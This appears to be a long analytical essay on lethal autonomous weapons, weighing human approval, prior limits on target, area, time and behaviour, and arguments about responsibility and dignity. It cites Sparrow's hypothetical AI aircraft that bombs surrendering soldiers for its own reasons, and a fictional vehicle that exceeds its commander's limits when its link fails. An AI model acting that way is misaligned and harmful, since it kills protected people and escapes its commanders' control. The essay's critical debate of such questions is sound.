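Once an operator nearly always says yes, her superiors have a reason to stop asking for her approval. They give her a veto instead, so that the machine proceeds unless she objects, and use the time saved to have her watch ten machines. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that this kind of supervision collapses under realistic conditions, because decisions come too fast and people trust the machine too readily. If she hardly ever uses the veto, it too starts to seem not worth keeping. It requires a radio link, which an enemy can detect or jam, and an operator whom the force could use elsewhere, so the last step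 is to launch the machines without either.

Two parts of the mechanism work against each other. Her corrections improve the machine only while she is really checking its output. Suppose she grows tired and approves the machine's identification of a fishing boat as a missile boat. If engineers treat her approvals as confirmation, the mistake enters the training data as a correct answer, and the next version is more likely to repeat it. Annett and Giordano warn of a similar problem, a decision loop that confirms its own assumptions because nobody keeps comparing its output with the outside world. The human may be removed in either case, but whether the remaining machine is competent depends on how long people kept checking.

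### The argument in premises

Stripped of its scenarios, the view comes to this:

1. Machines make combat faster than people can decide.
2. The side that waits for a person to decide loses.
3. The machine can do alone what it does in the team.
4. So the person will go.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that armed forces will do what keeps them from losing. This is plausible in a war for survival but less so in a small intervention, where killing the wrong people may harm a government more than responding slowly would.

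The first two premises are also true of only some fights. They fit a missile seconds from a ship, but not obviously a convoy of lorries that will still be on the same road in ten minutes. How many fights are of the first kind depends on evidence about reaction times and jamming. The Cipher Brief makes its case first for computer networks, where, by an industry tracker's count, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from a year around 2021 to less than a day in 2026. Yet a day is still long enough for someone to check a repair, and, as the piece points out, a mistake on a network usually compromises a system without killing anyone.

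The second premise can also fail when neither side waits. Petraeus and Flanagan describe two autonomous forces responding to each other until, within minutes, they are in an exchange that no commander intended. A side that waited for a person might have lost the engagement, but the exchange could harm both sides more than that loss would have.

The conclusion is a prediction, so someone can accept it and still regret it. Adams wrote that robotic weapons were leading armies somewhere "we may not want to go, but probably are unable to avoid". Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes the line to show how reluctantly many military people make the case. The article itself goes further and defends the weapons, which is a claim about what armies may or should do. Scharre wants people to keep certain decisions, but he makes a similar prediction. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez,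 he argues that competition pushes militaries to take people out of the loop, even though they do not necessarily want to. He finds the prospect frightening, and asks whether an AI would have shown the judgment of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm.

The two claims need to be kept apart because different things would count against each. A treaty against removing people would refute the prediction if rivals obeyed it, but they might still have been unwise to sign it. Nor would a proof that removing people is wrong show that it won't happen.

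### From the team to the machine alone

The third premise gets the least attention, probably because it sounds like common sense that a machine has shown what it can do if it performs well for a year and the person checking it rarely intervenes. But that record shows how well the machine and the person performed together, because the person's interventions, including those that prevented a mistake, contributed to it.

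Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. In a year, a machine proposes 1,000 targets to its operator. Of these, 900 are missile boats and 100 are something else, mostly fishing boats. The operator refuses 80 of the 100 wrong targets and, by mistake, 20 of the missile boats. The team therefore attacks 880 missile boats and 20 other vessels, so about 98 percent of its 900 attacks are correct.

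A commander who sees only this figure may conclude that the machine is ready to work alone. But if the machine had attacked everything it proposed, it would have struck 100 wrong vessels instead of 20, and its score would have been 90 percent. The operator refused only one proposal in ten, so anyone watching would have thought she had little to do.

In this example, the commander could find the answer by looking up the refusals, but real records are harder to use. After a refusal, someone has to establish what the vessel was, and a fishing boat that nobody attacked will be gone by morning. The operator may also send the machine to search elsewhere, where it makes proposals it would never have made alone. And commanders tend to try a new weapon where the water is quiet and the link is good, but they would want it to work alone in the opposite conditions, against an enemy who has had time to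 study what the weapon mistakes for a missile boat.

In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive operation to use only uncrewed systems. Petraeus and Flanagan write that it exposed no soldier in the initial assault and lost no machine to jamming. They also make clear that pilots in separate places watched shared video and coordinated everything by hand, and that the machines did not communicate with each other. People could easily credit the machines with a success that depended on these pilots. The operation is good evidence for uncrewed forces controlled by people, but hardly any evidence for machines that choose their own targets.

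A trial could test the premise directly. Engineers would freeze the software so that nobody could correct it midway, and randomly assign encounters to two groups. In one group, an ordinary operator could refuse targets. In the other, the machine would run alone from launch, with dummy weapons. The encounters would include ferries, decoys and jamming, and referees who knew what each vessel was would count the wrong attacks, the missed boats and the time taken. Having the machine record its choice before the operator answers would be cheaper, but it would not show how the rest of the mission would have gone without the operator.

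Such a trial would have to be large. If a machine makes *n* independent attacks without a mistake, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. The team in the example made a wrong attack about once in 45. To show that the machine alone does no worse, it would have to make about 135 attacks without a mistake, or more if it made any. To meet a standard of one wrong attack in 1,000, it would have to make about 3,000 without a mistake. The attacks would also have to differ from one another, because 3,000 passes over the same calm bay test little more than one pass does.

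The Cipher Brief, otherwise sympathetic to faster machines, concedes that such evidence does not exist for most of the autonomous capabilities forces are fielding or considering. It adds that an adversary's speed is no excuse for skipping the work.

### What the proponents can reply

Supporters of this view can argue that the software will improve. An operator's refusals reflect the software in use at the time, and the errors she caught are the ones engineers will fix next. In chess, programs improved until a human partner added little. The 90 percent figure may also understate what the machine could do alone, because it can propose doubtful targets when an operator checks them. Engineers could set a machine that works alone to attack only when it is more certain, though it would then miss more of the real boats.

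A better reply is that the machine can make worse choices than the team, as long as its speed makes up for them. In the invented example, suppose a quarter of the boats the team attacks fire first because the team has to wait for approval. The team then stops 660 boats in time. If the machine alone attacks all 900 before they can fire, it stops 240 more but also makes 80 more wrong attacks. A navy fighting for survival might accept one more vessel wrongly hit for every three more boats stopped in time. The machine's advantage is larger when the enemy has cut the link, because a team that insists on approval then stops no boats.

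I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the prediction, but it gives up the third premise, that the machine does alone what it did in the team. The claim is now that a force will put up with the difference. Before accepting that difference, a commander has to know how large it is and who is on board those 80 vessels, and the team's record does not contain this information.

Proponents can also cite rubber-stamping as a reason to remove the human. If operators approve everything, the team's record is the machine's own record, and removing them changes only the speed. This argument is logically sound, but showing that the machine has been acting alone doesn't establish whether it has been acting well. Operators who did not notice a wrong target before the attack are unlikely to report one afterwards, and Annett and Giordano point out that forces may assess the results through the same data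 systems that informed the decision.

### What the four aircraft would do

Petraeus and Flanagan would probably let the four uncrewed aircraft over the strait go on and attack, because the commander has already named the type of target, the stretch of water and the ninety minutes. But they would blame the commander for a plan that required the pilot's approval and didn't say what to do if the pilot couldn't give it, since they want people to settle such things before launch. They would also want more detailed limits. In their example, a commander authorizes strikes on armoured vehicles within a corridor but requires a human to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. A similar rule could let the aircraft attack a missile boat in open water but not when a ferry is close, because nobody could confirm the target with the link down.

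Believers in hyperwar would object to the plan even if the link worked. They would argue that if approval only slows the attack, the pilot should not have to give it, and they might ask why there is a pilot over the strait. Speed is a weak argument here, because the pilot has time to answer and only the jamming prevents a reply.

Whether the aircraft should attack then depends on the third premise. Before giving the order, the commander would need to know how often pilots on earlier flights refused a target that these aircraft proposed, and what the refused vessels turned out to be. If pilots refused one target in ten, and most of those were fishing boats, a good record achieved with a pilot is a reason to keep the aircraft circling.

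## The view that control can be exercised before the attack

Some writers accept that nobody may be able to approve or stop an attack once the link is gone, but argue that people still control it. They say that people control a weapon by deciding, before they activate it, what it may attack, where, for how long, and how it must behave. If this control is good enough, the machine can carry out the engagement alone and still do only what a person meant it to.

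### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", which is central to this dispute, comes from opponents of this view. The British campaign group Article 36 used it in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper responding to a 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence. The note described an uncrewed aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorizes the attack. From there, the ministry wrote, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed what the law requires. In March 2013 a minister nevertheless promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 thought the promise meant little until someone specified how much control, and asked for "meaningful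 human control over individual attacks".

It set three requirements. The operator and planners must know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people responsible must answer for the outcome. Article 36 expected that a human would always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, but called this alone "clearly not sufficient". One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon made several attacks that each needed someone to consider the target and its surroundings at the time. Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

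The 2013 paper also contains the starting point for the opposite view. It noted that ships' anti-missile guns and some "sensor-fuzed" munitions, which fire when their sensors detect a suitable target, already attack automatically. Defenders of these weapons argue that such attacks are lawful because the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where or for how long the weapon operates. Article 36 complained that the ministry gave no guidance on how tight such limits had to be, so supporters of prior control have to supply it.

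### What the definitions require

Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that supporters of meaningful human control have never agreed on what it consists of. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) start from weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows the target only through sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile. They think this pilot has meaningful control, so a definition that excludes this case is too strict.

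They also distinguish two reasons for demanding such control. Some people want it to make sure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war. Others want it as an additional rule, under which a weapon could obey every existing law and still be illegal because nobody controlled it. Prior control fits the first reason better. If the purpose is to keep attacks lawful, a person's absence at the moment of attack matters only when it makes an unlawful attack more likely.

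In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) compares four organizations' definitions and adds his own. He is a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to adopt the standard. Two of the four definitions come from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Definition | What it asks for | Must someone be able to intervene? |
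|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, a quick way to stop the attack | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Informed and conscious decisions, enough information to know the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators | No |
| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely human judgement, accountability | Yes |
| ICRC, 2017 | Predictability, supervision, limits on tasks, targets, place and time, an operator who understands the weapon and its surroundings | Yes |
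| DiNapoli, 2026 | A person able to understand and shape the system's outcomes | No |

Only the two American definitions allow for a weapon that nobody can stop. But CNAS (2015), which published Horowitz and Scharre's paper, told diplomats that the paper's elements describe how people control weapons that are not autonomous. It left open whether states should adopt the concept.

The ICRC wants both the limits and the veto. It has doubted whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets. DiNapoli answers that people control a system by designing and testing it, operating it, and supervising it, and that less of one requires more of the others. He cites C-RAM, the gun that shoots down incoming rockets. In its automatic mode, it relies on its engineers' judgment of what counts as a threat.

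Testing can remove some errors that a supervisor would otherwise have to catch. Engineers may find during months of trials that the software confuses two kinds of boat, and they can correct it. But trials can't show which boats will be in the area during a particular attack. Someone has to find that out shortly beforehand and set the weapon accordingly.

### Tracking, tracing and the people further back

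The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that do not mention a loop. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including facts such as whether an object is a tank. *Tracing* requires that what the system does leads back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. Wood (2026) sets out and criticizes both conditions in *Ethics and Information Technology*.

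An operator who approves every target without understanding the weapon may therefore fail to provide control. A machine that nobody is watching could in principle meet both conditions. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition. They argued that such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to morally relevant features of their surroundings.

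Wood thinks this requirement is too demanding for a tool. He imagines setting his office thermostat for a visit from a colleague with a medical condition who may fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat has no information about the colleague. If the room is too cold, Wood has forgotten a duty, but he has not lost control of the thermostat. Weapons cannot track reasons either, and he finds nothing in international law that requires them to.

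The example works because Wood knew about the visit when he set the temperature. If the colleague had arrived unannounced and nobody could change the setting until the next morning, Wood would still have decided how the thermostat works, but he would have had no control over whether it adjusted for the visitor. An autonomous weapon raises the same problem whenever a reason not to attack appears after launch. Tracking is too strict as a definition of control over a tool, but it identifies the responsiveness to reasons that prior control has to replace.

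Merel Ekelhof argues that control is spread across the whole targeting cycle, rather than held only by whoever fires. On this account, a weapon that attacks on its own takes over one step of a process that people otherwise control.

The F-15E crew that spared a church in Serbia shows both the strength and the limit of this account. Headquarters had supplied the coordinates, so people far from the aircraft had already made much of the decision, but they had made a mistake that the crew corrected at the last step. Ekelhof's account doesn't imply that people can be removed from that step. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) credits her and Eklund with finding four elements common to existing definitions, one of which is an effective means of intervening.

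### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood gives the fullest defence of prior control. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies them. He argues that meaningful control requires people in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

A *will-extending* system carries out what a person has already decided. If a soldier decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that can do this, each attack follows from his decision. A *will-offloading* system leads people to let the machine decide for them. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. The person using it begins to think only after it has made a suggestion, and may come to trust its suggestions more than his own judgment. So a weapon can be under meaningful control with nobody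 in its loop, and an analyst may have no control even if he approves every strike.

Wood considers the obvious objection that an officer who sets the parameters for target-recommending software seems to do the same thing as one who sets them for a weapon. He replies that the second officer must think through the whole engagement in advance, knowing that he will soon be unable to control the weapon. A careful officer will do this, but a hurried one may accept the default settings or let a program propose the search area, and so offload the decision before launch. The distinction therefore applies better to how machines are used than to the machines themselves. Wood partly accepts this, since he says that recommending software need not be will-offloading and that deploying a weapon competently takes more than switching it on.

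He also accuses Article 36 of proposing a "ban in disguise". He argues that requiring a person to directly control each attack rules out missile defences that few people object to, and perhaps munitions that scatter several warheads. The munitions example is weaker, because Article 36 allows one attack to include several targets. The missile defence example is harder to answer, unless switching on a defensive gun counts as the positive action that starts every attack it then makes.

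Wood's standard is sometimes too easy to meet. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it, and is using it criminally. By that test, a commander who releases a swarm he doesn't understand also has control. Elsewhere Wood requires that users can reasonably foresee a system's effects and know how to narrow the possible results. This stricter standard is the one worth defending because it connects control to who gets hurt.

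### Commanders and dog handlers

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*. They argue that direct control depends on a link the enemy will attack, and that it wastes the speed of autonomous machines. They model this on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it.

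Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. They present the vehicle's decision as good initiative.

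It probably is for an ambulance, but an armed aircraft that behaved this way would relax its limits when nobody could correct it. A commander who relies on prior control needs the limits to hold most firmly after the link fails. An earlier version of the idea, which Hepworth and colleagues credit to Devitt, fits weapons better. It uses directives modelled on advance medical directives, in which patients say what doctors may do if the patients can no longer answer for themselves.

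Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who deploy opaque AI with the handlers of military dogs. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants an AI system's future handler to be present while engineers train it, to try to trick or break it, and to help investigate its failures afterwards. The handler should refuse to use the system if conditions make it too dangerous, and should answer for what the system does, which addresses the worry that nobody would be responsible for a machine's mistake.

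Familiarity of this kind would make prior control much better, because someone who has watched the software fail knows which limits to set. But the comparison with dog handlers also counts against leaving the weapon alone. Wood writes that handlers accompany their dogs through virtually every phase of a deployment, and their knowledge helps partly because they are there to act on it.

### The four limits

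Prior control works by reducing the number of things a weapon could attack by mistake. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes testing a weapon by time, geography and discernment, which are similar to three of the limits below.

A limit on *target type* defines what the weapon may attack and how it must recognize it. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, though perhaps not from a bulldozer. A commander can require several sensors to agree, add a list of markings the weapon must never strike, or switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground makes it useless.

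Limits on area and duration can make up for poor recognition. The same weapon would be much less dangerous where there are no bulldozers than beside a building site. In farmland, Wood suggests using it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines but enemy tanks may still be there.

Limits on *behaviour* set what the weapon does when it finds something, when its assessment is uncertain and when its communications link fails. They might cap the number of attacks or require the weapon to break off if an unidentified vessel comes close. Some of these limits are physical. Wood notes that a drone with a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

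A commander can reduce a weapon's expected mistakes by limiting the area and duration of its search, even if the software stays the same. As a rough estimate, a weapon that meets *N* civilian vessels and mistakes each for a target with probability *p* will make about *Np* wrong identifications. *N* grows with the area, the duration and the density of traffic. Suppose the weapon meets 30 civilian vessels in ninety minutes and misidentifies one in 50. The expected number of mistakes is 0.6, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 45 percent. If the commander allows only fifteen minutes, the weapon meets about five vessels and the chance falls to about 10 percent. The weapon will also find fewer missile boats in the shorter time.

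### A mine, a gun, a munition and the aircraft

An anchored naval mine has firm limits on where it is and what it can do. But its targets are only crudely defined, because a mine triggered by contact, noise or magnetism detects little about who is on board. It may also stay live indefinitely. A commander who mines a strait against missile boats may know this week's traffic, but the ferries will come back after the war. Wood uses anti-tank mines to show that control need not be exercised at the moment of attack. A mine that disarms itself on a set date supports his argument, but one that stays live for decades shows only that people have accepted weapons over which they have little control.

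The Phalanx gun on a warship is the best case for prior control. It reacts to fast objects approaching the ship, its range is short, and the crew can turn on the automatic mode only when they expect an attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) explains that such modes keep ships and bases from being overwhelmed by many threats at once. People supervise these modes, but the crew may not have time to stop a first wrong shot, so they control that shot mostly through how and when they switch the gun on. The limits work because little except a missile flies at a warship that fast. Friendly aircraft are the main exception, and the crew can know in advance where they will be.

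A loitering munition that hunts tanks over a town for an hour is a far harder case. According to the British doctrine note of 2011, some autonomy was already achievable against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered places, but was expected to help little in cities and coastal waters. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but recognition is only part of the problem. Wood himself points out that a system can find enemy vehicles reliably without ever considering the civilians near them. It may correctly identify a tank but ignore an ambulance that has stopped beside it. The commander judged the likely harm by how the street looked before launch. He could restrict the munition to one street, for two minutes, and to a tank that a scout has just seen. Those limits might work, but the munition would then be little more than a homing missile, with no reason to loiter.

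The fourth limit determines what the four aircraft over the strait may do after the jamming begins. If the plan states only that the pilot must accept each target, they should circle or fly home, because attacking would violate a limit a person set.

The commander could have decided before take-off that the aircraft may continue alone under stricter rules. These rules might require that radar and camera both identify a vessel as a missile boat, that no unidentified vessel is near it, and that each aircraft attacks only once. The commander could also choose a ninety-minute period when no ferry is due, but could not avoid fishing boats this way because they have no timetable. On Wood's account, the aircraft would then be extending the commander's will, provided that the commander knew how often they confuse fishing boats with missile boats.

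### Objections and replies

Control exercised before an attack depends on facts that may change after launch. Wood replies that this is true of every weapon, since someone can step into the path of a bullet, and adds that a longer delay between launch and impact requires greater precautions. He is correct, but the delay here is far longer than a bullet's. A fishing boat travelling at eight knots covers twelve nautical miles in ninety minutes, so a chart of every boat's position at take-off would be too out of date to use by then.

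A commander can prepare for changes of a known kind. The aircraft could break off if they meet more vessels than expected, or if a ferry appears early. Changes that nobody thought of are harder to prepare for. A missile boat might stop to pick up survivors from another vessel, or its crew might try to surrender, but it would still be the right type of boat in the right place at the right time. Either the software must recognize such situations, or the limits must keep the weapon away from places where they are likely.

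A different problem is that modern software derives its rules for recognizing a boat from examples, and nobody may be able to say exactly what those rules are. DiNapoli replies that people can understand a system by testing it thoroughly. Johannes Kepler, for example, described how the planets move more than fifty years before Isaac Newton's laws explained it. Wood also rules out weapons that go on learning in the field, so the commander at least launches the same software that the engineers tested.

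Unlike the planets astronomers study, an enemy may try to deceive. One who studies the software can disguise missile boats as trawlers, and if engineers respond by loosening the recognition settings, they put real trawlers in danger. Wood concedes that nobody can be sure how an AI system will behave in a new environment. The best answer is to rely as far as possible on limits that do not depend on learned software, such as fuel, a timer or the number of missiles on board. These limits restrict how many wrong attacks there can be and how far away, though they do not prevent one. A boundary on a map is less secure than it looks, because an enemy who jams the data link may also interfere with satellite navigation.

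A group of machines can also produce a result that nobody set any one of them to produce. Horowitz and Scharre worry that a single failure could lead a weapon to attack many wrong targets, and Wood notes that networked systems, unlike dogs, can spread one error across many platforms. The calculation above assumed independent mistakes. If all four aircraft run the same software and it misreads one common design of fishing boat, they may attack every boat of that design. The average number of mistakes over many missions could be the same, but the worst mission would be much worse. Hepworth and colleagues also expect a machine to divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines, and a limit could get lost at each handover.

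DiNapoli replies that a person can control a swarm without following every drone in it, because she can correct the swarm if she learns that some drones have acted against her intent. He compares this to stopping the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. This is supervision, which needs a working link to the swarm. Control before the attack needs a cap on what the whole group may do, and engineers have to test the machines as a group. If the jamming also prevents the four aircraft from communicating with one another, they cannot share a cap of two attacks, and the commander would have to give each aircraft its own cap.

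### Which limits must hold

The duration must be shorter than the time the commander's knowledge of the area stays reliable. That might be several hours in open sea closed to shipping, but only a minute or two in a busy street.

Knowing a target's type must be enough to decide whether an attack is acceptable in that place, so recognizing the type accurately is not sufficient by itself. In an empty desert, it may be enough to know that something is an enemy tank, but in a town someone also has to weigh the harm to people nearby, and a list of target types is not enough for that judgment.

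The weapon must be able to stay within the area's boundary without outside help. A small, empty area can make up for weak recognition, because the weapon will meet few things it could confuse with its target. In a very large area, even a low error rate produces many mistakes, so excellent recognition is not enough. CNAS (2016) says that weapons that choose their own targets over a wide area raise new legal, ethical and safety questions, even when people have programmed the parameters.

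The limits on behaviour must still apply if the communications link is lost, and must cover the group as well as each machine. If a weapon's assessment is uncertain, or its commander did not provide for the situation, it has to hold fire. The person who sets these limits must also have seen how the weapon fails. A commander who merely accepts the manufacturer's settings is relying on limits chosen by someone who may never have considered the place where the weapon is used.

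A ship's defensive gun can meet these conditions, and so could aircraft over a stretch of sea that civilian vessels have left, but a munition searching a town for an hour cannot. The four aircraft over the strait would need a plan for jamming and a record of few mistakes in similar traffic, and the commander would have to know roughly how many fishing boats to expect in the next ninety minutes. If he cannot find out, he should not let the aircraft attack without the pilot.

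## The view that a human must decide each use of lethal force

A commander who controls a weapon only before it is activated needs good software and a good forecast of what the weapon will encounter. Both may improve, but some opponents of autonomous weapons think a person must decide each use of lethal force however much they improve, even if machines aim better than people do. These opponents argue that someone must answer for each death, that killing by machine violates human dignity, and that the law of war requires human judgement.

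Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, makes the strictest demand. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) calls for a treaty that would require an "informed and considered human decision" about the lives at stake in each use of force. Asaro also rejects approval in name only, arguing that the person deciding needs training, information and time to deliberate.

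### Who answers for the deaths

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur paper, made the argument from responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007), a title that Article 36 reused six years later. He imagines an aircraft, run by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It attacks for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

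1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for a choice the machine made from its own experience.
3. The commander cannot either, because his orders influenced the choice without determining it.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. So nobody can answer for these deaths, and it is wrong to use such a machine in war.

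Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He writes that we treat them like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result.

On the second premise, Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who do not answer for what their children do after leaving home. On the fourth, he says that destroying a robot might satisfy a wish for revenge, but it would be punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the robot if we later found it was innocent. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing by risking it in place of a soldier. Sparrow expects robots to resemble child soldiers for the foreseeable future. A child can choose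 whom to shoot, so his commander does not fully control him, but the child does not understand enough to bear the blame.

Critics mostly dispute the third premise. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that responsibility follows authority, and that any gap in responsibility comes from institutions' choices. He points out that the US Navy relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. Rifles and missiles never had intentions either, and the people who authorized their use were always responsible. According to the magazine *Reason*, the legal scholar Hollis argues similarly that people who are held accountable for war crimes by forces under their command could also be held accountable for deploying robots that violate human rights.

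The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than this. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known that the subordinate planned it, and then failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for the doctrine to apply.

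Those who would hold the commander responsible do not need that doctrine, however. An officer who launches a weapon can be held responsible for his own decision to launch it, as he would be for firing a gun. That could justify convicting him if he was careless, but not if he tested the weapon thoroughly and took every precaution, and it still bombed the surrendering column. The navy can relieve a captain of command without proving that she personally did anything wrong, but losing a command is a small penalty for a massacre.

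Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. An officer who volunteers has less reason to complain of unfair punishment. But the relatives also wanted to know why the soldiers died, and an officer who accepted responsibility months earlier cannot tell them.

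Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. It concerns machines that form and revise their own aims. He accepts that a weapon that is merely hard to predict may be comparable to long-range artillery, where the commander takes the risk that shells will land off target. An aircraft that runs fixed, tested software and looks for one type of boat is much closer to artillery than to the machines he has in mind. Its commander can be held responsible for sending it, provided he knew how often it makes mistakes.

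Requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force does not always settle who is responsible for it. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer combines radar and other data into icons marked friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame for believing it. His approval makes him responsible only for what he was able to check.

Heyns suggested naming the responsible person before each use, recording what the weapon does, and reviewing the footage every time it kills someone. These steps would help investigators, but Filler warns that a record of how a system reached its decision does not by itself make anyone accountable.

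### Killing without anyone judging the case

The dignity argument would apply even if there were always someone to blame. Its first premise is that killing a person, even an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed, is so grave that another person has to make the decision and bear its moral burden. The second premise is that a machine can match sensor data to a description of a target but cannot understand what a life is worth. The conclusion is that a machine wrongs the people it selects and kills, because nobody has considered whether they should die.

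Heyns calls this an overriding consideration. If it is wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, neither their accuracy nor evidence that they save lives overall can justify it. Presenting his report, he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Asaro compares killing in war with a trial. He thinks that even if a computer gave more accurate verdicts than judges, the accused would lose the right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding.

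The comparison with a trial is loose, since a sniper does not hear the targeted person's side before firing. At most, that person has a chance that the sniper will decide not to shoot.

The Holy See, the central authority of the Catholic Church, makes a similar argument. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, quoted by the American bishops' conference in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), describes moral judgement as involving "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". He concludes that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), he wants such decisions to remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". In November 2026 the Holy See made the argument at a United Nations weapons conference,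 complaining that artificial intelligence has made war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data" (quoted in Payne, *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*).

The standard reply is that shells and mines also kill without anyone judging the individual target. A gunner who shells a trench five miles away knows nothing about the individuals in it, including whether one is about to desert. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) moved from an argument about blame to the claim that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy fighters. A published response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference between these and accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons but concedes that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept of dignity is ambiguous. She advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

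Defenders of the argument can accept the example of mines, since Heyns lists the lack of human deliberation as one reason states banned landmines. The example of the shell is harder for them to answer, but they can say that someone decided to attack that trench at that moment, knowing there were people in it. Asaro asks for a decision about each use of force, which doesn't have to mean a separate decision about each victim.

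But a commander who sends a weapon to destroy the tanks in one field within the next five minutes makes roughly as specific a decision about their crews as the gunner made about the soldiers in the trench. On this reading, the dignity argument rules out broad orders but permits narrow ones, whether a shell or a drone carries them out. It is a strong objection to a drone that hunts over a town for an hour, but a weak one to a drone that attacks what a scout has just seen.

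Anyone who treats dignity as overriding must accept that more people may die as a result. Suppose that in one campaign, attacks that people approve kill twenty civilians, and machines working alone would have killed ten. The dignity argument still requires human approval, although the ten extra victims would presumably have preferred to live. Heyns replies partly that soldiers sometimes show mercy when the law would let them shoot, and that a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do better than that. This is a good reason to value human soldiers, but it concerns how many people survive, so someone would have to weigh the lives saved by mercy against those lost to human error.

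### Judgement and the law of war

Three rules of the law of war matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the steps attackers must take to check their targets and limit that harm. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

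Asaro argues that these rules cannot be applied mechanically. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side at the other's expense. A farmer who carries a rifle past a checkpoint may be guarding his goats or joining an ambush, and he may look the same either way. Proportionality is no easier to compute. As Heyns notes, a target's value changes constantly during a conflict, and the legal standard refers to what a "reasonable military commander" would do.

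Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, fears that autonomous weapons will fail to distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender, because they do not understand context as people do. Her comments appear in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

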